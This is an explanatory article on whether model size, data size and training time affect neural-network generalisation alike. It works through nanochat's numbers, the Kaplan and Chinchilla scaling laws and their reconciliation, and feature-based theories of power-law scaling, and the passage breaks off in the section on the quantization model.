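# Do Training Time, Data Size and Model Size Affect Generalisation in Similar Ways?

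## The three resources and what it would mean for them to act alike

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the program's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to bring its output closer to the right answer. A network generalises when it also does well on examples that were not used in training. Researchers can reliably improve generalisation by giving the network more parameters, showing it more data, or training it for longer. As any of the three increases, the error usually falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. This similarity suggests that all three might be forms of one thing, "scale", and that a lesson learned about one might carry over to the others. Whether it does depends first on how each resource is measured, and then on what "alike" means.

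### One small model, counted out

In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the complete training code for nanochat, a small language model for chat. The blogger Willison (2025) put the price of training a basic version at about $100, for four hours on eight rented graphics processors. The model reads text in short pieces called tokens, which average a little under five characters, and learns to predict the next one.

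One trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has a listed model size, N, of 560 million parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts N differently. It leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token, because the scaling curves were cleaner without them.

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, here 524,288 tokens (eight processors, each with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens), measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training time, t, is the number of steps, which is 21,400 in this run. Hours would be a poor measure because slower machines need more of them for the same work. This copy was projected to take 10.5 hours for the 21,400 steps alone, compared with four for Karpathy's whole recipe. Training time also excludes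 the time a finished model spends working out an answer for a user, which the field treats separately as inference-time compute.

Data size, D, is the number of tokens the model processes during the run, the same definition as in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Here it is 21,400 × 524,288, or about 11.2 billion. If some of the text is repeated, the number of tokens without the repeats is smaller than D and is called the unique data.

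Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues set out a standard way to estimate it. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is C ≈ 6ND, which for nanochat is 6 × 560 million × 11.2 billion, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. This estimate is close enough for this model. The log of another run of the same design, also on Hugging Face, lists 3.49 billion operations per token, while 6N gives 3.37 billion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies that need to check whether a model crosses a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

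The three resources are used to lower the test loss, which is the average prediction error on text that the model did not train on. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero, one half gives 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits. The nanochat copy finished at 0.81 bits per byte (roughly, per letter), or about 3.9 bits per token, which is the uncertainty of a choice among fifteen equally likely tokens. Part of this loss, called the irreducible loss, will always remain because people do not write predictably. More parameters, data or steps can lower only the rest, called the reducible loss.

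A model can also overfit, meaning that its error on the training examples keeps falling while its test loss stalls or rises, because it has started to memorise incidental details of those examples. It has far more opportunity to do this with a text it sees a hundred times than with one it sees only once.

### Axes that overlap

Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, compares a model to a telescope. Model size is the aperture, "the length of training or amount of unique data" is the exposure time, and increasing either reveals fainter detail. The analogy treats training time and data size as a single resource, which is right for most language models.

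This is because D equals batch size times steps. In one-pass training, where no passage is repeated, a longer run at the same batch size always uses more data. For example, doubling nanochat's steps to 42,800 also doubles its training text, to 22.4 billion tokens. For such a run, the curves of loss against steps and loss against data are the same curve with the horizontal axis in different units, where one step is 524,288 tokens, so their similarity is not a discovery. Compute is not an independent variable either, since it equals 6 × N × batch size × steps.

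*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) relates these quantities in one equation: unique data × epochs = batch size × steps, where an epoch is one full pass through the data. If the batch size is fixed and there is only one epoch, unique data and steps must rise and fall together. To vary one without the other, an experimenter has to change the batch size or repeat the data. The table applies this equation to nanochat, assuming the original run repeats no data.

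| Change to the run | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens processed (D) | Steps | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 million | 11.2 billion | 11.2 billion | 21,400 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Twice the parameters | 1.12 billion | 11.2 billion | 11.2 billion | 21,400 | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Twice the steps, new text | 560 million | 22.4 billion | 22.4 billion | 42,800 | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Twice the steps, same text again | 560 million | 11.2 billion | 22.4 billion | 42,800 | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
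| Twice the batch, half the steps | 560 million | 11.2 billion | 11.2 billion | 10,700 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row has half the training time of the original and the same data and compute. Whether the model is equally good depends on the batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, so enlarging it makes each step more useful and the run needs fewer steps. Past a certain point, which Kaplan and colleagues call the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and a bigger batch mostly wastes computation. Because step counts are hard to compare without knowing how much text went into each step, they convert each run's count to the fewest steps that could have reached a given loss before fitting a curve to training time.

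Repeating data separates the axes more drastically. The annex to the European Commission guidelines lists a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about ten trillion tokens in all. It also lists a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. The two models have similar N, D and C. But the annex mentions no repetition for the second model, and if none of its text was repeated, it saw almost 200 times as many different tokens as the first. The formula 6ND does not account for this difference, which may well affect test loss.

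This matters even for the best-known results. The default run of Kaplan and colleagues had 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of 22.9 billion. On the full collection that is nearly six passes, so data and training time were separate quantities in their experiments, unlike in one-pass training. According to *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, learning early in a run looks much as it would with fresh examples, and the damage from reuse builds up later. For years few language models trained long enough to reach that later stage, because developers ran out of compute before they ran out of text. Maleki and colleagues think text is now becoming the first to run out, as training collections approach the size of the accessible internet.

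### Four claims inside "similar"

The claim that model size, data and training time affect generalisation in similar ways may mean that their generalisation curves have the same shape, that the curves have the same exponent, that one resource can replace another at a steady rate, or that models improved by different resources end up with the same abilities. People easily switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

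The weakest form of similarity is for loss to follow the same shape of curve as each resource grows. That shape is usually a power law, in which multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion. It appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls such laws a remarkably consistent finding for parameters, data and compute, as long as the other factors are not limiting the model, but it also warns that the form may partly be an artefact of how researchers fit their curves.

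The scaling exponent is the steepness of that line, and two curves can share a shape but differ greatly in steepness. In an invented example, resource A has an exponent of 0.5, resource B has an exponent of 0.1, and both start from a reducible loss of 1.

| Amount of the resource | Loss when A grows | Loss when B grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4× | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 16× | 0.25 | 0.76 |
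| 64× | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 1,024× | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Loss follows a perfect power law in both A and B, but halving it takes four times as much of A and 1,024 times as much of B. A company could routinely afford the first increase but not the second. This difference is easy to miss on a graph because the scale of the horizontal axis is a choice. If B's logarithmic axis is compressed fivefold, its line falls exactly on A's. A match in one experiment is also weak evidence that two resources act alike in general, because the fitted constants change with the architecture, the data and the details of the optimisation, as Maleki and colleagues stress.

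The resources could also be exchangeable, meaning that more of one could make up for less of another, as a long exposure can make up for a telescope's small aperture. Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, argue for a very strong version, in which only the product of model size and training time matters, given a suitable measure of size. A network half as large by that measure, trained for twice as long, would then be as good as the original.

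Two resources can have equal exponents without being substitutes for each other. Suppose that the reducible loss is 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data, in units where the starting model has N = 1 and D = 1 and therefore a loss of 2. The two resources enter the formula in the same way, each with an exponent of 0.5. If only the data increases, reaching a loss of 1.2 takes 25 times the data, and reaching 1.1 takes 100 times. No amount of data brings the loss down to 1.0, because the model is too small and the term 1/√N stays at 1. Four times the data and four times the parameters together would reach 1.0. If the loss were instead 2/√(N × D), four times either one alone would be enough. Early evidence suggested that model size and data behave more like the first case, since Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns whenever they raised one and held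 the other fixed.

Finally, resources that affect test loss alike may still produce models with different abilities, because test loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose half of a test is factual statements and half is worked proofs. A model that scores 1 bit per token on the facts and 3 on the proofs has a loss of 2, and so does a model with the reverse scores. If extra parameters mainly helped with facts and extra training mainly with proofs, the loss curves could match in shape and exponent, and even allow exchange at a constant rate, while the resulting models differed in ways a user would notice. Beren also cautions that clear scaling laws exist only for parameters, the quantity of a fixed kind of data, and loss on held-out text of that same kind. A model that keeps improving at predicting internet text may improve only very slowly at new mathematics, which makes up very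 little of that text.

Forecasters of AI progress care whether the three resources act alike because the effects of some take much less compute to measure than the effects of others. A single nanochat run, with its loss checked every 250 steps, yields about 85 points on the curve for training time but only one on the curve for model size, and the next point on that curve requires a new run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) reports that including such intermediate results makes scaling predictions substantially more accurate. However, these results can stand in for models nobody has trained only if training time and model size are alike in the sense that the forecast needs.

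## Measured scaling curves for model size, data and training steps

The first broad measurements were of the effect of data size. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks at the Chinese company Baidu to translate, predict text, classify images and transcribe speech. For each task, they took subsets of the training set, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The work used about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

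On every task, the error followed a power law once the subset was large enough for the network to beat guessing. Statistical theory had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents were about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.09 for predicting characters, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for images. Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but hardly altered its slope.

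The exponent depended on how the researchers scored the networks. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when any of the top five guesses could be right. Hestness and colleagues recorded how many parameters the best model had at each data size D, but did not measure how error falls as model size grows. The number of parameters grew more slowly than the data, roughly as D^0.69 for most of the word models.

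In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size on each of nine datasets. They fitted a formula with one power-law term for data, another for model size, and a constant for the irreducible error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the images, and it predicted the error of the larger runs to within about 5% on average.

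| Dataset | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR10 (small images) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR100 (small images) | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Aircraft | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Penn Treebank (news text) | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| WikiText-2 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The curves for data and model size had the same shape but different exponents. The data curve was steeper on eight of the nine datasets, by a factor ranging from 1.2 on ImageNet to 4.6 on WikiText-2. Longer training may explain part of this difference, because the image networks trained for a fixed number of epochs (90 on ImageNet), so a run with twice the images also had twice the steps.

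### Separate exponents for parameters, data and steps

Kaplan and colleagues measured all three resources on transformer language models. For model size, they trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters until further steps brought almost no gain. For data, they trained one large network on subsets of the text and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. For training time, they used the loss curves of runs with plentiful data and corrected each step count for batch size, as described earlier.

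| Resource | Exponent | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls by 5% |
| Data | 0.095 | Loss falls by 6% |
| Steps | 0.76 | The part of the loss above a floor falls by 41% |

Model size and data look alike here. The step exponent is ten times the first and eight times the second, but it measures something different, as the joint formula for model size and steps makes clear:

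L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the corrected number of steps, and L is the loss in nats, the unit based on the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The first term is a floor set by model size, and more training cannot bring the loss below it. The exponent of 0.76 applies only to the loss above that floor, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted the other two exponents to the total loss.

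For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives a floor of 2.35 nats. The loss is 0.31 above the floor after 10,000 steps and 0.05 above it after 100,000. If the exponent were measured from the total loss, without subtracting the floor, it would be 0.09 at 10,000 steps, about the same as for data. At 100,000 steps it would be only 0.02, because further steps could remove at most the remaining 0.05 nats. Ten times the parameters would still lower the floor by 0.38. With model size fixed, training time therefore resembles the other resources for part of a run, after which further steps have little effect.

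Kaplan and colleagues used a different kind of formula for model size and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N is 0.076, α_D is 0.103 (slightly above the value from the data curve alone), N_c is 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c is 1.8 × 10¹³. If either resource is unlimited, its term vanishes and leaves a plain power law in the other. Model size and data enter the formula differently because Kaplan and colleagues assumed that it should behave like a series in 1/D when data is plentiful, since the sampling noise behind overfitting shrinks as 1/D. They called this principle speculative and noted that a symmetric formula was possible with one more constant. Their formula fits well except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens. It implies that a model with eight times the parameters needs about five times the data to avoid an extra penalty from overfitting.

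The large step exponent led to Kaplan and colleagues' practical advice. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer should enlarge the model until the gain from more parameters equals the harm from fewer steps. At that point the ratio of the step term to the size term equals the ratio of their exponents, 0.077 to 0.76, so training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above what the model would reach with unlimited steps. They concluded that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. With a thousand times as much compute, the model would be about 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times as much text.

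### The Chinchilla law and its constants

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One method found the lowest loss that any training run reached at each level of compute. A second compared the final losses of models of different sizes trained with the same compute. Under both methods, the best model size and amount of data each grew as about C^0.5, where C is compute, so the best use of 1,000 times more compute would be to train a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times more data.

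"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for about the same compute. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while an earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also predicted text better on all 19 parts of a separate test collection. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its training data, though it is only one comparison at that scale, and Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text.

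The third method was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss added by finite model size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Every run used its training data only once, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe the third term as covering both the limited sample and the limited number of steps. The Chinchilla law therefore has no separate exponent for training time, and β cannot be compared directly with Kaplan's exponent for data or for steps.

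This third method gave a somewhat different split from the other two, 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found out why. The original losses were not public, so the researchers recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the same formula.

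| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α, for model size | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β, for data | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team confirmed. Stopping early also explained their implausibly narrow error ranges, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The main text of the 2022 paper also rounds β to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

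The choice of which version of the law to use has a large effect on the diagnosis of a model. The next table gives the values from each version, in nats per token, for Chinchilla (N = 70 billion parameters, D = 1.4 trillion tokens).

| | Original, rounded | Original, full precision | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
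| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Gain from twice the parameters | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Gain from twice the data | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Under the rounded original constants, limited data adds about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited parameters, so the next doubling of compute should go into more text. Under the replication's constants, the two add about the same amount, so it makes little difference which one a developer doubles. The replication attributes to irreducible loss about half of what the original fit attributed to limited data.

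The replication also fits the rest of the evidence better. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which their first two methods supported. The new constants imply about 20. The new exponents for model size and data are also statistically indistinguishable, which is the best support so far for the claim that the two curves are similarly steep. Both exponents are fairly close to one third, the value that one theory proposes for all the exponents.

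More data can still only partly make up for a smaller model. With the replication's constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would need 2.6 times the data to match its loss, and a model a quarter of its size would need 21 times. A model an eighth of its size could not match it with any amount of data, because the size term alone would exceed Chinchilla's whole reducible loss.

### Why the two studies recommended different splits

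Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warm-up, then lower it gradually over the rest of the run. Large changes early on make fast progress, and small ones at the end let the model settle to a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decline over about 130 billion tokens for nearly all their runs. At 10 billion tokens, the learning rate would still be almost at its peak, so a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through) taken then would have a higher loss than a model whose learning rate had been planned to finish declining at that point.

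Even when no text repeats, plotting loss against steps within a single run gives a different curve from plotting loss against data across finished runs. The single-run curve makes short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models performed clearly worse when the planned learning-rate decline was more than about 25% longer than the actual run, and they argued that this error had helped push Kaplan and colleagues towards larger models.

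The penalty is real, but it explains little of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then changed one feature of the set-up after another, in over 900 training runs. They started from Kaplan's exponent of 0.88, the value before the correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. The table gives their results on one of two text collections, and the other gave similar numbers.

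| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the network's last layer included | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Decline of the learning rate matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count changes the curve's slope, because it understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which for small models was at least as long as the best run. Small models needed extra text to finish it, so data seemed important at small scale and the need for it seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The fixed batch of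 524,288 tokens also left the small models with only a few hundred training steps, which is probably too few.

Matching the learning rate decay to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without any decay. This is probably because the runs that mattered in Kaplan's comparison all ended before the learning rate had fallen by 1.5%. They all missed the reduction in loss that full decay brings, so every loss was too high but the ranking of model sizes changed little.

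*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to Kaplan's exclusion of the vocabulary parameters, combined with the small size of the models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter. For a model with two layers and a width of 128, Kaplan's count is about 393,000 parameters, which leaves out another 6.4 million in the vocabulary table. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, including the table adds only about 5%. Exponents fitted to the two counts will not match until the models are large enough for the table not to matter.

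Under both explanations, the problem arises mainly in small models, which are the ones researchers can train in large numbers, and the even split still holds. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same split on a second collection of web text, and a split of 0.53 to 0.47 on computer code.

### How far the exponents can be trusted

Kaplan's exponent for model size is 0.076 and Chinchilla's is about 0.34. Most of the difference comes from whether the formula includes an irreducible loss, E. If the replicated Chinchilla law were exactly right and data were unlimited, fitting a power law without E to models of 10 million and 1 billion parameters would give an exponent of 0.11. Fitting it to models of 100 million and 10 billion parameters would give 0.06. Kaplan's value lies between the two. An exponent is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a resource reduces loss unless its formula and range of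 model sizes are also given.

The irreducible loss, E, is hard to estimate because no model has come close to it. E has to be inferred from how the curve bends, and a small error in it changes the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. The recommended split barely changes for models of Chinchilla's size, but it becomes uncertain at larger scales. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the replication is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

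Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly than a power law at the upper end of their range, so a power law fitted to their smallest runs would give a different forecast from one fitted to their largest. They did not include this slowdown in their formula, and warned that the formula might still overestimate the best model size for large compute budgets.

The additive form assumes that extra data removes the same amount of loss whether the model is large or small, whereas in Kaplan's formula for N and D, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who used a similar additive form, said they did not claim it was the true relationship. Several formulas can fit the same runs about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this problem for scaling laws.

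*Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's sum with a law that keeps its exponents but links model size and data as Kaplan's law does. In one test, on training runs from Farseer, a large 2025 scaling study, both laws account for more than 99% of the variation in loss. But the error of Chinchilla's sum is about three times that of the linked law when predicting loss for models larger than those in the fit, and more than twice as large for larger amounts of data. When the fit uses the full set of runs, the two laws do about equally well on the most distant predictions. If the linked law is right, α and β do not measure the separate effects of model size and data, and equal exponents would be weaker evidence that those effects are similar than the Chinchilla replication suggests.

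## A model in which all three resources limit how many features are learned

The fitted formulas describe how loss falls, but they do not explain why it follows power laws or why the exponents for model size and data are so close. In the standard explanation, a model learns features from a very long list in order of importance. Model size, data size and training time each limit how far down the list it gets, and the reducible loss comes from the features it has not learned.

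Suppose the task is to reproduce a jagged curve by adding up waves. The first few slow waves give the overall shape, and each faster wave adds finer detail. In the theory, the k-th wave is feature k, and leaving it out adds a loss proportional to 1/k^a, where a is a constant greater than 1. If a model has learned the first K features, its remaining loss is the sum over all later features, which is roughly proportional to 1/K^(a−1). If a = 2, everything after the hundredth feature adds up to about 1/100, and everything after the two-hundredth to about 1/200. Loss is therefore a power law in the number of features learned. The exponent for parameters, data or steps then depends on how the number of features learned grows with that resource.

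Real data has this kind of structure. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, broke down small photographs and Wikipedia text into independent patterns and ranked them by variance, meaning how strongly each pattern differs from example to example. From about the tenth pattern on, the variances fell as a power law, with no gap separating important patterns from noise. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes the same decline inside trained networks, including language models. However, a pattern's variance is not the same as its importance for a particular task, and the theory needs a separate exponent for each.

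### How many features each resource buys

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* works out the consequences for all three resources at once, using a simplified learner whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. The learner can use these features only through N random mixtures of them, each with one adjustable weight, so N represents model size. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The learner may reuse examples throughout training, so D in this section means the number of unique examples. Feature k has variance proportional to 1/k^b.

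If only model size is limited, the learner learns about the first N features, because N adjustable weights can match at most N independent quantities. Limited data has the same effect. A hundred points on a curve are enough to determine the heights of about a hundred waves, provided the points contain no random error and training continues until the fit is complete. In both cases the number of features learned, K, is proportional to the resource, so the loss falls with exponent a−1.

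Training time works differently because gradient descent learns weak features slowly. Each correction to a weight is proportional to the prediction error times the feature's value. When the error comes from that same feature, the correction is proportional to the feature's value squared, which on average is its variance. The error in feature k therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/k^b, so learning the feature takes a number of steps proportional to k^b. After t steps, the model has learned about t^(1/b) features, and the loss has fallen as t^(−(a−1)/b).

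The exponent a−1 does not hold for very easy tasks, where a is greater than 2b+1. The cut-off at feature N is gradual, so even the strongest feature keeps a small error, which adds a loss of about N^(−2b). On these tasks, that loss is larger than the loss from all the missing features. The exponent for both model size and data is therefore the smaller of a−1 and 2b, although a rarely exceeds 2b+1 in natural data.

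The table gives an example with a = 2, b = 1.5 and all constants of proportionality set to 1. Each row shows how much of each resource is needed if the other two are unlimited.

| Features learned | Remaining loss | Parameters | Unique examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 200 | 200 | 2,828 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 400 | 400 | 8,000 |

Halving the loss takes twice the parameters or twice the data, but about 2.8 times the training steps, because the scaling exponent is 1 for parameters and data and 0.67 for steps.

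These exponents determine how best to divide compute between model size and training time. Compute, C, is proportional to N × t, and some of it is wasted if either size or time limits learning much more than the other. The two limits stay balanced when t grows as N^1.5, which makes C grow as N^2.5. N should therefore grow as C^0.4 and t as C^0.6. With a thousand times the compute, the best model is about 16 times as large, trains for about 63 times as many steps, and has about a sixteenth of the loss.

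The size of this asymmetry depends on b. The total variance of the features is finite only if b is greater than 1, so in this model time has a smaller exponent than model size on all but the very easy tasks. As b approaches 1, the two exponents converge and the split becomes even again.

In one-pass training, every batch is new, so only model size and training time limit what the learner can learn. A finite batch adds some noise to the loss but doesn't set a floor on it. Loss therefore scales with data by the same exponent as with training time. In the worked case, halving the loss takes twice the unique data if the learner can reuse it indefinitely, and 2.8 times the data if it sees each example once. According to this theory, data resembles model size when it can be reused indefinitely and training time when each example is seen once. An exponent for data means little unless the source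 also states which setting it comes from.

The Chinchilla exponents come from one-pass runs, so the theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. The original fit had this gap, and *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* cites it as support, but the two exponents were nearly equal once Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit. That result is still consistent with the theory if b is close to 1, but the Chinchilla exponents are no longer evidence for the asymmetry.

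### Why data and model size can trade places

Maloney and colleagues had earlier solved a similar model without training time. They computed the best possible weights directly, which amounts to assuming unlimited steps. They also assumed that a feature's importance is proportional to its variance, so that a and b are equal. The world contains M features in all, and the test loss is approximately

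L(N, D) = L₀ × [(1/N + 1/D)^(a−1) − (1/M)^(a−1)]

where L₀ is a constant. The formula requires regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because without it the loss shoots up when N and D are nearly equal.

Exchanging N and D leaves the formula unchanged. If a = 2, L₀ = 1 and M is very large, a model with 100 parameters and 100 examples has a loss of 0.02. Doubling either one lowers the loss to 0.015, and doubling both lowers it to 0.01. Increasing them in equal proportion works best, which agrees with the even split Hoffmann and colleagues measured. If one stays fixed while the other grows, the loss levels off.

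The symmetry arises because each of the N quantities inside the model and each of the D examples in the dataset is a random mixture of the same features. Exchanging the two sets of mixtures in the equations for the test loss gives the same answer. Physicists call this kind of exact correspondence a duality. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) extends the solution to any strength of regularisation, and discusses the suggestion that the duality explains why the measured exponents for model size and data are nearly equal.

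Maloney and colleagues showed the shared limit in an experiment with photographs. They passed 15,000 images through a layer of random features and measured how far the power law in the variances extended. Adding features extended the power law further, but only until the number of images became the limit. The layer had to be nonlinear, because a linear layer only recombined the 3,072 numbers that describe each image and added no useful features, however wide it was.

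The last term in the formula describes how the power law ends. Once N or D comes close to M, few features are left to learn and the loss stops following the power law. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this in the language models of 2022, and the value of M for language is unknown. The number of features could therefore be finite even if the loss follows a power law over the whole range measured.

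### Four regimes and two kinds of exponent

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse on a graph. Either the resource being increased is the scarce one, or it is already plentiful and something else limits the model. Applying this distinction to both data and model size gives four regimes.

| | Data grows | Model size grows |
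|---|---|---|
| The growing resource is scarce | Exponent depends on the data, usually below 1 | Exponent depends on the data, usually below 1 |
| The growing resource is plentiful | Exponent close to 1 | Exponent close to 1 in the width of the network |

The exponent of 1 in the bottom row comes from averaging, by an argument that does not depend on the task. As a small network trains on ever more data, its loss approaches a floor set by its size. The remaining loss above that floor is due to chance in which examples are in the training set, which shifts the trained network away from its ideal state in random directions. To a first approximation these shifts cancel out on average, so the average extra loss depends on their squared size, which is the variance. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, and so is the extra loss.

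The same reasoning applies to a very wide network trained on a small, fixed dataset. Its random starting weights make its predictions vary between runs, with variance proportional to 1/width. Halving the extra loss therefore takes twice the data or twice the width. Because the number of parameters in a deep network grows roughly as the square of its width, doubling the width takes about four times the parameters, so the exponent for parameters is 0.5.

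Bahri and colleagues tested both predictions. They trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on datasets much larger than that, and networks 64 to 11,585 units wide on only 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several datasets, architectures and loss functions.

Like Kaplan's exponent for training steps, these exponents apply only to the loss above a floor, so a high exponent can come with very small gains. Kaplan and colleagues had already assumed the 1/D behaviour in their joint formula, and Bahri and colleagues gave a more general argument for it.

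When the growing resource is scarce, the exponent depends on the data. Bahri and colleagues explain this by geometry as well as by features. Suppose the examples lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, and the model fills in the gaps between known points. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points, so progress is slow when d is large. If the model joins the points with straight segments, the loss falls with an exponent of about 4/d. The same exponent applies to model size, because a network with more parameters can divide the surface into more pieces. With d = 8, both exponents would be 0.5, and halving the loss would take four times the data or four times the parameters.

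Bahri and colleagues checked this with artificial tasks in which one network learned to imitate another and the number of input dimensions was known. The exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image datasets the match was less clear, partly because the number of dimensions has to be estimated.

Their evidence for the duality comes from linear models. In one experiment, they took the internal features of EfficientNet-B5, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and used them to fit a simple classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then varied either the number of training images or the number of features. The two loss curves were almost identical, both with well-chosen regularisation and with very little. This is a stronger result than equal exponents, because the curves agreed even where they were not power laws. But the features were fixed beforehand, and the experiment counted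 the features available to the classifier, so it does not establish that adding parameters to a network that is still learning its features would have the same effect.

### Discrete skills in place of features

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) replaces the features with separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and each prediction depends on one quantum. The k-th most common quantum is needed for a fraction of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so a network that has learned the n most common quanta has a reducible loss proportional to 1/n^α.

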